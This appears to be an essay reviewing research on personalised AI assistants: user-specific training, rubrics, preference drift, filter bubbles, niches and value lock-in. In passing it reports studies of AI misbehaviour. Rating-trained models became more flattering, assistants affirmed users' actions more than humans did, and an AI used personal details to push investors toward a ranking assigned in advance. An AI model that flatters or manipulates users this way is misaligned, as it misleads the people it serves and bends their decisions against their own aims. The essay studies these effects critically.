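*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the best test with real people. In 2023, about 1,500 people rated AI replies for the PRISM dataset. Two years later, 530 of them, from 52 countries, returned to try models trained on those ratings. Each person talked with four models side by side, without knowing which was which. The conversations covered a topic of their choice, their values, a controversial issue and their emotional wellbeing.

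One of the four was an ordinary version of Llama 3.1, a fairly small open model. The researchers trained the second on everyone's pooled ratings, and the third on the same ratings with a short code for each user, so that it could adapt to that user's ratings. The fourth had no extra training, but its instructions described the user, either by demographics alone or with a summary of their past preferences.

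| Model | Chosen as best first reply | Rating out of 100, compared with ordinary model | Weekly price people would pay, compared with ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the user's own ratings and others' | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Trained on pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Ordinary model | 22.0% | – | – |
| Told about the user in its instructions | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

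The prices were hypothetical, on a scale from $0 to $10. Training on the pooled ratings produced most of the improvement. Adding the personal code raised ratings by only another 1.46 points. That increase was statistically significant, but the code made no statistically significant difference to which model people ranked first after a full conversation.

Longer replies explain part of the results. Each extra 100 characters in a first reply multiplied the odds that people would choose it by 1.57, and both trained models wrote more than the ordinary one. After Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the personally trained model kept a significant lead over the ordinary model, while the model trained on pooled ratings lost more of its lead. The model given a description of the user wrote the shortest replies, which accounts for much of its poor results. A more capable model might also have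 used the description better, since following a written profile takes some skill. Fradkin and colleagues predicted large gains from written instructions, but they used a much more capable model and gave it accurate statements of each simulated user's tastes.

The personal gain may be small because each person had supplied ratings from only a few conversations. Outdated ratings are a less likely cause, since 92% of people who were shown what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave said it still reflected their views. People were also somewhat inconsistent. The model they rated highest was also the one they ranked first in only 69% of cases, so even a perfect model of someone's tastes would lose some comparisons.

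Most research on personalisation uses AI models to simulate users, so Kirk and colleagues tried that too. They gave GPT-4o each participant's profile and had it hold the same kinds of conversation. It ranked the four models in the right order overall, but it picked the participant's favourite only 32% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. A developer who relied on such tests could learn which method is best on average but not whether it suits a particular person.

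### When people notice the tailoring but don't rate it higher

In two experiments from September 2026, people could tell that an AI had tailored its answers to them, but this did not improve their opinion of the AI.

In the larger study, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind researchers had 992 people discuss relationship problems with an AI for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's AI had a memory of earlier sessions, another's had a summary of a long questionnaire about the person, and a third's had neither. People clearly noticed when their AI was tailored to them, but they did not rate it as more useful, competent or appropriate than the untailored AI, and they felt no closer to it. All three groups found their AI more useful and felt closer to it as the days passed.

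After the first session, people with a tailored AI were less inclined to take its advice, by 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations. The memory group's AI had no stored memories to use that day, so the instructions to personalise may alone have put people off. The gap narrowed later in the week for the group whose AI had the questionnaire.

In the second experiment, reported in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), 240 American investors ranked three stocks that were about equally good, talked to an AI and ranked them again. The AI always argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance. For half of the participants, it connected its arguments to facts about their lives, such as their job, income, household and values. For another half, chosen separately from the same 240 people, it matched its way of talking to their personality.

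Neither form of tailoring detectably changed any of seven ratings of the AI: the quality of its replies, its correctness, intelligence and likeability, two kinds of trust, and whether people would use it again. Rahman and colleagues could rule out a difference as large as 0.4 standard deviations for every rating except likeability, though they chose that threshold after seeing the data.

However, the AI influenced people's decisions more when it used facts about their lives. With those facts, 59.2% of people changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% without them, and they moved further towards the ranking the AI had been assigned. They also reported feeling more influenced. Matching their personality had no reliable effect. The company data and the recommendation were the same in every group, so the difference came from connecting the arguments to the person.

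Both experiments were too small to detect slight improvements. Akbulut and colleagues designed theirs to detect effects of about 0.3 standard deviations, and the extra 1.46 points out of 100 in PRISM-X would almost certainly be smaller than that. Their results are consistent with tailoring helping a little, but make it unlikely that tailoring greatly raises people's opinion of the AI.

### How much of the gain needs different standards?

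We can compare the Arena estimates with PRISM-X by how often a personalised reply would beat each alternative. For PRISM-X, we calculated the win rates in the table from the odds of choosing each model's first reply.

| Personalised reply compared with | Arena votes, simulated users | PRISM-X, real people |
|---|---|---|
| One generic model for everyone | 65% | 59% |
| A system that uses people's preferences but doesn't know who is asking | 62% | 53% |

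Knowledge of the user accounted for 69% of the gain in utility in the simulation and about a quarter of the gain in ratings in PRISM-X. The simulation gives the system perfect knowledge of each user and ten finished replies to choose from, so its result is closer to an upper limit on the possible gain from differences in style. PRISM-X shows what one method achieved with a small model and very little data per person. A current assistant with months of someone's chats should do better than that, but how much better is a guess.

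In the experiment with abstracts and charts, Wang and colleagues called a criterion shared if it also appeared in more than 60% of other people's rubrics for the same task. Shared criteria, such as supporting claims with specific numbers, made up 67.9% of the criteria for abstracts and 70.7% of those for charts. The rest were personal. For example, one writer liked numbered points in an abstract and another avoided them, and some chart-makers insisted on error bars while others cared more about the underlying code.

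| Task and method | Gain on shared criteria | Gain on personal criteria | Portion of the total gain from personal criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts, notes | 0.3 | 6.2 | 91% |
| Abstracts, retraining | 1.9 | 9.4 | 70% |
| Charts, notes | 6.1 | 19.6 | 57% |
| Charts, retraining | 8.8 | 13.8 | 39% |

The last column weights each gain by how common that type of criterion is. Personal criteria made up about 30% of the rubrics but produced 39 to 91% of the improvement, probably because the agent could already do most of what everyone wanted, especially in writing.

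Some of that improvement might not need different standards for different people either. A criterion counts as personal even if half of the other users share it, and people who never mentioned error bars might still be glad to have them. Numbered points are different, because the writer who avoids them would be worse off if the agent used them. A better general agent could satisfy people who care about different things, as long as they don't want opposite things.

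Wang and colleagues say that the gains of up to 8.8 points on shared criteria carry over to other users. This is a reasonable inference, but they didn't give one person's agent to another person. They did combine what agents had learned from several people into a single agent. For charts, the combined agents improved by 1.1 to 3.3 points on new tasks, compared with 2.2 to 5.0 for agents adapted to one person. For abstracts, two of the three methods of combining left the agent 2.7 and 2.3 points worse than if it had learned nothing, and the third improved it by 1.0. The comparison is rough because the combined agents learned from different people than the individual ones did. Still, it suggests that a common standard works tolerably for charts, but that the writers' preferences for abstracts conflicted.

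### Did anyone lose?

None of these researchers report how many people ended up worse off, so we can't tell whether personalisation is a Pareto improvement. An average gain of 5.8 points could mean that most people gained a little, or that some gained a lot while others lost. In PRISM-X, people still picked the ordinary model's first reply as their favourite in 22% of conversations, but someone whose choices are inconsistent would sometimes do that even if the personalised model suited them better overall.

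Some groups clearly did worse with some kinds of tailoring. People in PRISM-X rated the model that had a description of them lower than the one that had no information about them. Zhang and colleagues found that tailoring brought only marginal benefits on average, even for recent models, and lowered quality for some open models.

People who give an AI little feedback may be at particular risk, because a system that learns from reactions has little information about what they want. They are also common. *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) built 1,000 test cases from the logs of a large Chinese assistant, and most came from people who rarely or never rate replies. It is probably sensible to leave such users with a good default until they say what they want.

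The harm from misjudging someone also depends on what the AI adjusts. When Fradkin and colleagues scored replies written for one simulated user by the tastes of another, the average loss was only 0.01 points. That average includes both users who shared the first user's tastes and users who hated them. An unwanted table wastes a few seconds, whereas acting on a mistaken belief that Karl cares most about income could harm him much more.

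### From better answers to better lives

Satisfaction with an answer is some evidence that it helped, particularly when the answer is all the person wanted. A researcher has less to correct when her agent already writes abstracts the way she likes. But the participants were writing abstracts for other people's prize-winning papers, so no one's career depended on the result.

Ratings are a worse guide when people enjoy something that doesn't help them. In PRISM-X, an AI grader scored the models' behaviour from 1 to 10. It found the trained models half a point more flattering and agreeable than the others, and more inclined to act like a friend. Among replies of the same length, people's ratings were 2.25 points higher out of 100 for each extra point of flattery, although they were 4.88 points higher for each extra point of specificity. If Karl rates an assistant highly because it praises his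 plan to take the senior post, it has met his standard for a conversation but done nothing for his evenings. Other researchers have followed people for weeks to see how such an assistant affects them.

The five-day experiment on relationship advice comes closest to measuring how part of a person's life is going. Personalisation had no detectable effect on people's confidence that they could handle things. Akbulut and colleagues also cite a 2025 trial by Kirk and others in which giving the AI access to past chats had no effect on people's social and emotional health. But although the AIs in both trials had facts about their users, nobody had asked the users what they counted as doing well, so neither trial tests whether an AI that serves a person's own standard for life would improve that person's life.

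Small gains from tailoring style therefore don't show that the gains from serving such a standard would also be small. Ruth and Karl disagreed about a choice between two jobs, and giving each of them the right advice was worth several points out of ten. Arguments that draw on people's circumstances can change their decisions, as they did when the investors reconsidered their rankings. But in that experiment, the AI used what it knew about the investors to promote a ranking unrelated to what they wanted. Nobody has yet run the matching experiment, in which an AI asks people what they are trying to achieve and advises them accordingly, and researchers ask them a year later how it went.

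## Do the standards people give an AI reflect what they care about?

Suppose Karl writes a rubric for his assistant. He asks for accurate answers but rates the long ones highest. He asks for jobs that leave his evenings free, but when the assistant recommends one that would keep him on call every night, he realises his request didn't say what he meant. A few years later, his children prefer to spend time with their friends, and he cares more about pay. In each case, the assistant could follow his rubric exactly and still fail to give him what he cares about.

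### What a crowd's criteria leave out

OpenAI has published thousands of criteria that people wrote or rated for replies to contested requests. They come from the study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries that the company also used to check its Model Spec. After ranking four replies to a request, participants rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). They could also add and rate their own. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) turned the results into two rubrics for each of 986 requests.

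The full rubric keeps every usable criterion, about 15 per request, even if some of them conflict. For each criterion that a reply meets, it scores

average rating × (number of raters)^¼

The fourth root gives more weight to criteria that more people rated, though each additional rater adds less weight. If 16 people give a criterion an average rating of 8, it adds 8 × 2 = 16 points, while a criterion that only its author rated adds at most 10. Criteria with negative ratings subtract points. Hitzig and colleagues then divide the total by the highest score any reply could get.

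A language model makes the shorter core rubric by rewording the criteria so that meeting them is always good, merging duplicates, and picking up to four of the highest-rated ones that don't conflict. People review the results. A reply's score is the share of these criteria that it meets.

To test the rubrics, 982 people ranked new replies to 140 of the requests. In individual comparisons, people preferred the reply that scored higher on either rubric a little over 60% of the time. When Hitzig and colleagues combined everyone's rankings into one order per request, each rubric matched about 75% of the pairs. This figure is higher because the combined ranking doesn't show how many people disagreed with it. If seven people in ten agree with the majority on a typical pair, a rubric that picks the majority's favourite 75% of the time will agree with individuals 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 60% of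 the time.

The core rubric did as well as the full one, but pruning can still remove criteria that people care about. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one person wanted relevant Islamic context, and another wanted no moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it. The core rubric includes neither criterion. It rewards a neutral tone, cited economic advantages, simple analogies and a mention of gender equality. A reply can therefore get full marks and still disappoint both people.

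When a manager asks how to avoid hiring women without being sued, the full rubric includes both a clear moral objection and a neutral tone that doesn't scold. The core rubric drops both. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core rubric often reflects the dominant views among their participants. Comparing it with the crowd's combined ranking can't show what participants with other views lost, because a rubric scores well on that comparison by agreeing with most people.

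### What people say and what they reward

CoVal compares a crowd's criteria with a crowd's choices. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compares what individuals said mattered to them with what they rewarded, using PRISM data on 1,396 people. Before talking to any model, these people rated the importance of seven qualities in an AI, including factuality, safety and creativity. They then rated 29,347 replies, seeing up to four to the same request.

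Length had the largest effect on ratings, although the survey had no question about it. People rated a reply 5.6 points higher out of 100 if it was one standard deviation longer than its rivals. Relevance to the request raised ratings by 3.7 points, and refusals or disclaimers lowered them by 2.1. People gave safety an average importance of 80 out of 100, yet cautionary phrases made almost no difference to their ratings. But a reply can be safe without such phrases, and wanting a longer reply was often reasonable because most were short, with a median of 57 words.

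Chen and colleagues tried two ways of measuring whether people reward the qualities they say they value. The first used features of the text, such as counting numbers and names to judge how factual a reply was. On this measure, stated priorities were almost no help in predicting what people rewarded. The second used other participants' opinions of the model that wrote the reply. Here, people who gave a quality a higher priority rewarded it more, by an average of 0.93 points per standard deviation of priority. The effect vanished when Chen and colleagues deliberately matched each priority with the wrong quality.

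People who say they value facts tend to prefer models that others find factual. They probably reported their priorities fairly accurately, but used a word that the researchers' text measure didn't capture. However, the evidence concerns models rather than single replies, and a model that scored well on one quality usually scored well on the rest.

People perceived longer replies as more factual, so an AI that learns from their ratings may learn to write more when they wanted it to check its facts. Asking people for their reasons doesn't solve this problem, because their reasons closely matched how factual or helpful they thought a reply was but had little to do with its measurable features.

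People's concrete requests about answer length predicted how much weight they gave length in later conversations, but their relative priorities among the seven qualities did not. Those who had asked for shorter answers gave length less weight, and those who had asked for longer answers gave it more. An instruction such as "answer in under 100 words" is therefore likely to help an assistant more than "be efficient".

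People differed in how much they rewarded length. Chen and colleagues' estimate of the spread implies that about 9% of people prefer shorter replies, if these tastes follow a normal distribution. That matches the estimate from Arena votes. But with only a few conversations per person, estimates of a person's tastes from half of their conversations barely correlated with estimates from the other half. Without personal information, a simple model ranked 65.8% of pairs of replies correctly. Adding the most useful personal information raised this by 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of what people in general like raised it by 1.11.

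Some ratings may not express a preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites decades of research in which people answered questions on which they had no opinion, or made up an opinion on the spot. People can also mean different things by the same word, as when one rater uses "helpful" to mean informative and another uses it to mean emotionally supportive. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of requests.

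However, inconsistent raters are not always careless. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) analyses 404 people who judged the same moral scenarios in several sessions. Their answers were less stable when the scenario was difficult and when they took more considerations into account, and slightly less stable when they took longer to decide. A developer who discards inconsistent raters may therefore lose some of the people who thought hardest about their answers.

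### Finding out what you meant

People often can't state their criteria until they have seen them applied. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), participants needed criteria to grade an AI's outputs, but had to start grading to discover what their criteria were. The study calls the resulting changes "criteria drift". Some participants added criteria after seeing mistakes they had not anticipated, and others reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of those who reinterpreted their criteria first wanted every item in a list to be a proper noun, then saw the AI's outputs and decided it was enough for most items to be.

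Those two may have realised that their original rule was too strict, or they may have lowered their standard to what the AI could manage, as Karl did when he decided that two evenings were plenty. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises the same doubt about its participants, who may have been reacting to the particular outputs they saw. One way to find out would be to show people outputs from a better model. If they went back to wanting only proper nouns, they had lowered their standard to suit the weaker model.

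When the 15 people in *Aligning Human and LLM Judgments* (2024) revised their criteria, they often made them more specific, although some broadened them. Many tools still require users to state their criteria at the start, according to *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026).

*iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026) presents a revision tool in which a writer creates a rubric and an AI uses it to grade a draft, explain each score and suggest changes. The writer can then edit the rubric. The AI also grades the rubric on how well its criteria fit the task, how clearly its levels differ and how descriptive its wording is.

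In one experiment, 36 people wrote rubrics with different kinds of help, and an AI judge scored the rubrics out of 100. The average was 86 for people who used the full tool, 80 for those who saw scores without explanations, and 78 for those who got only general comments. These scores measure how well people constructed their rubrics, so Karl could get full marks for a clear, detailed rubric about pay and commuting that left out his children.

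Only six people went through the whole cycle of writing a rubric, applying it to a text and revising it. They made 1.9 rounds of revisions on average. One noticed that the AI was marking grammar under "organisation" and narrowed that criterion to structure. Another said that using a rubric immediately "helps me spot flaws in my rubric right away", but found it overwhelming to judge the rubric and the essay at the same time. The study had no comparison group, so it shows how people revise their criteria but not whether the revisions bring those criteria closer to what they care about.

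### Wanting something else later

Even a carefully revised standard can go out of date. Most people in PRISM-X still agreed with what they had written about AI two years earlier, but they were rereading their own words, and it's easier to agree with an old statement than to produce it again. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a 1964 study in which people answered the same political questions months apart, and on several issues their two sets of answers were only weakly correlated. Broad wishes about how an AI should behave may last longer than opinions on particular questions.

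People may also judge advice differently after they have experienced the results. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that feedback given right after a conversation probably gives too much weight to surface qualities and misses outcomes that emerge later. Karl may need several months in a job before he can say whether the advice to take it was good.

People's later ratings are hard to interpret if their standards have changed since the earlier ones. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) includes a sensible correction for this. The study tuned an AI that generates research ideas to people's ratings, then collected a second wave of ratings that included control ideas from the first. Suppose the AI's average rating rises from 5 to 6, but the average for the unchanged control ideas also rises, from 5 to 5.8. Then only 0.2 points of the AI's gain come from better ideas,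 and the other 0.8 points come from more generous judging.

Using an AI may change what people consider acceptable. In a study by Akbulut and colleagues, participants got relationship advice from an AI over five days and became more accepting of people seeking friendship and care from chatbots, and especially of people telling chatbots intimate things. This happened whether or not the AI was personalised. Because everyone in the study talked to an AI, we can't tell how much of the change came from the conversations rather than from answering the same questions twice.

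### Learning from clicks and approval

A system can also infer people's standards from their behaviour. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that this favours impulse over considered judgement. Clicks and viewing times are easy to record, and quick emotional reactions are more frequent and predictable than reflective choices. An algorithm trained to predict behaviour therefore learns mostly about those reactions.

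What the algorithm learns affects what people see next. Suppose a job site shows Karl 50 adverts for highly paid posts and 50 for part-time ones. He clicks on 30% of the highly paid posts out of curiosity, and on 10% of the part-time ones, which are the kind he would consider taking. That makes 15 clicks against 5, so if the site allocates the next 100 adverts in proportion to clicks, 75 will be for highly paid posts. In the following two rounds the number rises to 90 and then 96, although Karl's tastes haven't changed. He might eventually conclude that hardly any part-time jobs exist.

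Lerman presents no new data, and most of the research she draws on concerns social media, where people scroll through whatever appears. Someone who asks an assistant a question has at least said what they want. But the assistant's developer may still train it on approval, which has a similar weakness. If praise raises a reply's rating whether or not the user's plan is sound, a reward model will learn to score praise highly. A personalised one could learn which kind of praise works on Karl. Kirk and colleagues found that training on people's ratings made their models more flattering.

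Longer studies cited by Akbulut and colleagues give some reason to worry. In Luettgau and others (2025), people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships, but their well-being did not improve. Ibrahim and others (2026) found that people who repeatedly used a flattering AI came to find human company less satisfying. Those people might have rated the AI highly after every conversation.

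### Keeping control of the work

In a writing experiment, personalising an AI's suggestions made people feel less in charge. In *AI Personalization Paradox*, Qin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 46 people highlight anything they thought important in two opposing articles, then write an essay with an AI's help. For 24 people, the AI drew its suggestions only from their highlighted passages, while for the other 22 it drew on the full articles. Everyone knew which method their AI used.

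| | AI used the person's highlights | AI used the full articles |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the articles highlighted | 45% | 5% |
| Number of edits while writing | 588 | 1,847 |
| Share of the final essay that was unedited AI text | 92% | 71% |
| Sense of autonomy (1 to 7) | 4.39 | 5.38 |
| Sense of ownership (1 to 7) | 3.72 | 4.80 |

The gaps in autonomy and ownership are large, roughly 0.9 and 0.8 standard deviations. Qin and colleagues think people began highlighting to "feed the AI" rather than to understand the articles. If so, the highlights also became a worse guide to what people found important, since someone who marks nearly half of a text has not been very selective. Within the personalised group, those who highlighted the most felt the least ownership and were the least satisfied.

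The sample was small, and average satisfaction did not differ detectably between the groups. Participants never told the AI what they thought made a good essay, so the experiment shows what can happen when an AI tailors its help to traces of someone's behaviour. A writer who supplied criteria and drafted the essay herself might feel quite different.

The effects in the five-day trial of relationship advice were smaller and more mixed. In a test at the end, personalisation did not make people more likely to accept impossible suggestions, but those whose AI remembered earlier sessions accepted slightly more of the plausible ones (0.17 standard deviations). They also revealed 3.3 personal details per conversation, compared with 3.0 in the group without personalisation, though that difference could be due to chance.

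One form of personalisation seemed to protect people's willingness to consult other people. By the end, participants whose AI had a memory or no personal information were less comfortable seeking advice from friends and experts than they had been at the start, but those whose AI had a summary of their questionnaire answers were not. Their comfort ended 0.29 standard deviations above that of the group without personalisation for experts and 0.25 above for friends, although the difference for friends narrowly missed statistical significance. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that an AI working from a questionnaire seems more like a machine, so people are less inclined to treat it as a substitute for a friend. Consulting friends matters for Karl's standard as well as his social life, because a friend may be the first to tell him that he talks about his children more than his job.

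### Can people correct the standard themselves?

A developer could address many of these worries by letting people see and edit the criteria an AI applies to them. People seem to want this, since participants in PRISM-X preferred methods that ask people what they want over methods that infer it from chat history or demographics.

Visible criteria make disagreements easier to locate. In one CoVal request, a parent asks for help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". The core rubric rewards a reply for affirming that same-sex relationships are as legitimate as any others. A parent whose religion teaches otherwise could point to the exact criterion they reject, which they couldn't do with only a reward model's score. Hitzig and colleagues suggest removing a disputed criterion and checking whether the ranking of models changes. But the rubric comes from the crowd, so seeing it helps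 this parent only if the assistant lets them change it for their own conversations.

Some evidence suggests that corrections improve the work. When doctoral students and data analysts corrected the rubrics their AI agents had learned, the agents' next first drafts met more of their criteria. But the researchers graded those drafts against the same people's final rubrics, so we can't tell from this result whether the rubrics captured what mattered to them. In both of Bai and colleagues' controlled experiments, the full tool did not significantly increase people's sense of control, even though they found its feedback more helpful than at least one of the alternatives. The writers in Qin and colleagues' study knew how their highlights steered the AI and could choose every highlight, yet they felt less autonomous.

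People also can't delete a criterion that isn't on the list. Nobody in PRISM had rated the importance of length, but length affected their ratings more than anything else Chen and colleagues measured. Hitzig and colleagues warn that an AI that grades its own replies against a rubric may also learn to address the items superficially or at great length.

An assistant could compare a person's written standards with their ratings and ask about any mismatch. It might tell Karl that he left length out of his rubric but rates longer answers six points higher, and ask whether he wants longer answers or just more facts. He would then be correcting both his ratings and his rubric. After only a few conversations, though, the assistant could easily be wrong about the pattern, and Karl might agree with it anyway.

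## Does serving each person's standard split people into niches?

A niche is a group whose members share a standard of success and compare themselves mainly with one another. If Ruth measures success by income and Karl by free evenings, AI that makes it easier for each to live by their own standard may lead them into different niches, with different friends, advice and ideas of good work. That could suit both of them. Robert Nozick, who also hoped varied standards would protect people's self-esteem, argued that a utopia for everybody would have to consist of many different communities.

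### A world for each standard

Nozick asks us to suppose that anyone can create a world and its inhabitants by imagining them. The creator can't decide what the inhabitants will want, and the inhabitants can leave for worlds they imagine themselves. A world is stable if nobody in it can imagine another stable world where they would rather live. Bader explains in *The framework for utopia* that Nozick counts a stable world as a utopia because the people in it can't imagine a better one by their own standards.

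No world passes that test for everyone. Ruth and Karl both value income and free time but weigh them differently, so they are best served by different working hours and taxes. They need separate utopias, each shared with people whose standards are compatible with their own.

In real life, people form communities instead of imagining worlds. Nozick's framework lets them found, join and leave communities run on any principles, as long as nobody forces anyone else to live in one. A strict religious order and a town of workaholics could exist side by side. People who believe that everyone should live as they do could still live that way among themselves and try to persuade others. If everybody wanted the same things, one community would be enough, because variety is not the framework's aim.

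Nozick also has an argument for readers who think there is one best way to live. Nobody knows enough to design it in advance, so a society that tries many ways of life and lets people abandon the bad ones has a better chance of finding it. Bader thinks this is a good argument for experimenting, but that it does little to support Nozick's minimal state, which only protects people from force, theft and fraud. A more active state might get closer to utopia, for instance by making it cheaper to move.

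### Leaving, growing up and deciding together

A bad community can look stable because it is hard to leave. Suppose life in Karl's town is worth 5 points to him and life elsewhere would be worth 8, but moving would lose him 4 points because he would leave friends behind and have to look for a new job. He stays, although he can imagine somewhere better. Niches that exist mainly online are much easier to join, but they may still be hard to leave if a member's friends are there or if an assistant has spent years learning to serve that person as a member.

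A community can also depend on someone who wants to leave. If a commune can't survive without its only doctor, forcing her to stay might leave more people satisfied by their own standards than letting her go. Bader uses a case like this to show that we can't use Nozick's ideal to decide what to do when we can only approximate it. We would have to weigh the doctor's loss against everyone else's, which brings back the problem of comparing one person's points with another's.

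The test also doesn't account for where people's preferences come from. A community that brainwashed its unhappy members into loving it would count as a utopia. So would a society where every assistant gently persuaded its user to be content with their current niche.

Children don't choose their community. They grow up with their parents' standard, and by the time they are free to leave, it may be the only one they know how to use. Nozick saw that children would somehow have to learn about the alternatives, and that their communities might object. An assistant would make this learning harder if a parent set it up to teach only the family's values, and easier if it answered a teenager's questions about other ways of life.

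Finally, imagined worlds are isolated from one another, but real communities share rivers, roads and elections. Bader points out that Nozick's framework can satisfy everyone's wishes only about their own community. Karl can join a community with short working hours, but if he and Ruth disagree about a national tax, they can't both get their way. The choice of framework is also shared, so people who would prefer another one still have to live under it.

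AI could make shared decisions harder even if it serves each person well. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, notes that writing hundreds of official comments or applications used to take a lot of work, and that AI can make it easy enough to overwhelm the institutions that receive them. If Ruth's and Karl's assistants each file fifty objections to the other's favourite plan, both assistants have done as they were told, but the planning office can't read them all. Großmann argues more generally that AI systems that each do what their users want do not necessarily produce a good society. This claim rests on argument and on other people's studies, mostly of interacting AI agents.

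### Four ways to drift apart

People could lose a shared set of facts if assistants tell them what they already believe. Suppose Ruth and her brother disagree about who does more for their parents. Each describes the quarrel to an assistant, and each hears that they are right. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that AI models affirmed users' actions 47% more than humans did. In two experiments with 1,604 people in total, participants who got a flattering reply about a personal conflict became surer they were right than participants who got a more critical reply.

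Personalisation can add to this. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) stored users' opinions in AI memory systems and checked whether models later adopted the mistaken ones. With one system, this happened on 24.8% of moral questions, but on only 15.7% if the assistant had disagreed with the user in the stored conversation. But when the stored information was accurate, it corrected the model on 72 to 87% of moral questions and 38 to 43% of scientific ones.

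**Common standards for judging work** could disappear for a different reason. If one data analyst's assistant always requires error bars and another's grades mainly on tidy code, both analysts may get excellent marks from their own assistants, but an employer can't tell from those marks whom to hire. There is little direct evidence on this harm. In the experiment with abstracts and charts, people still shared most of their criteria.

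People may also lose **contact with people unlike them**, even if everybody agrees on the facts. Someone who can get advice, company and praise within their niche has less reason to deal with anyone outside it. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions spread, describes experiments in which people became more extreme and more hostile to the other side after talking in like-minded groups, but less hostile after talking in mixed groups.

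The remaining danger is more that people become fixed in old preferences than that they grow apart. An assistant that has learned what Karl wanted last year may keep steering him towards it.

### A model of changing norms

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, study this last danger with a mathematical model and simulations. The Google DeepMind researchers represent a person's values as a position V. The assistant has its own estimate of that position, M, and the values that would work best in present conditions are at E. In its simplest form, the model has two rules for each step of time:

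change in V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

change in M = λ(V − M)

The person learns from experience and moves towards E at a speed set by w. The assistant pulls the person back towards its estimate, M, with strength α, and updates M at speed λ. Because M is an average of the person's past values, it is always somewhat out of date.

If conditions change at a steady pace, the person eventually follows them with a constant delay of (1 + α/λ)/w steps. The delays below use the model's usual learning speed of w = 0.05.

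| Assistant's pull (α) | Assistant's updating speed (λ) | How far the person lags behind |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 steps |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 steps |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 120 steps |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 steps |

A strong pull therefore does the most damage when the assistant updates slowly. If conditions are stable, the person eventually catches up and the pull does no lasting harm.

The full simulations track 1,000 people and their assistants, with values in 60 dimensions. They include random exploration and a pull towards the average of each person's social contacts. Tomašev and colleagues vary the assistant's pull, its updating speed, the strength of social influence, and how conditions change. After a sudden shock, people took much longer to recover when α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1. In one run of 150 steps, a population with α = 0.1 recovered quickly from an extreme shock, while one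 with α = 0.5 remained far from recovered.

The researchers call this value lock-in, though in the two equations above it is long-lasting rather than permanent. If conditions stay the same after the shock, a person without an assistant closes half of the remaining gap every 14 steps. With an assistant and λ = 0.1, closing half of the gap takes 32 steps in the long run if α = 0.1, and 89 if α = 0.5. A society with frequent shocks might never catch up.

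People in the model have little reason to notice the problem. They use an assistant more when its estimate matches their values, and the two can match closely even when both are out of date. With the usual settings and a steady pace of change, people would use the assistant 99.8% of the time, no matter how strongly it pulled them back.

The delay can also spread to institutions. In an extended version of the model, laws and customs move partly towards what people already value. If institutions respond to people as fast as people learn, then without AI, society changes at half the pace of outside conditions. With AI, this fraction falls to a third when α equals λ and a seventh when α is five times λ.

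All of this is mathematics and simulation, with no data on real people. The model also measures welfare as closeness to E, not by people's own standards, so someone who is happy with old-fashioned values counts as badly off. Tomašev and colleagues say they make no ethical claim by this and that resisting a social change can be right. Their "alignment strength", α, is how much the assistant influences its user. An assistant that served Karl perfectly and never changed his mind would have an α of zero and would not delay changes in his values, though it could still be slightly out of date when it acted for him.

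The same model contains an argument for niches. Suppose two people live in different conditions, so one would do best at +1 and the other at −1. If each is influenced as strongly by the other as by their own experience, they settle at +1/3 and −1/3. As social influence grows, both approach 0, which suits neither. Some separation lets groups keep values that fit their own circumstances.

### What happens when researchers change what people see

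Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) describe a conflict between personalisation and solidarity in a paper, published in *Position*, whose title calls for AI "optimized for our well-being". They accept that people need autonomy but argue that too much personalised choice can create echo chambers and fuel polarisation. Companies measure whether each user is satisfied, and check for effects on society afterwards, if at all. The paper presents an argument without new data, and the studies it cites for echo chambers are from 2019 and 2022 and concern recommendation systems. It also cites a theory that people want both to be unique and to belong, which suggests a limit to how far they would choose to separate.

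People worried about online "filter bubbles" before AI assistants existed, but early experiments gave this concern little support. During the 2020 US election, for example, researchers gave some Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds and showed others fewer posts from like-minded sources. Neither change detectably affected polarisation.

In a newer experiment, Liu, Hu and colleagues also found that more slanted recommendations did not measurably polarise people's attitudes. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), they built a copy of YouTube and changed how slanted its recommendations were. According to Pavlak's *YouTube's Algorithm and its Effect on Political Polarization* (2025), just under 9,000 people watched videos about gun control or the minimum wage, choosing each from four options. But they watched for only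 23 minutes on average, according to the University of Pennsylvania, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of years of use.

Ranking can polarise people. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports an experiment in which a ranking that combined personalisation with rewards for engagement polarised its audience more than a neutral ranking did. Since the first ranking did both at once, we can't tell how much of the effect came from personalisation.

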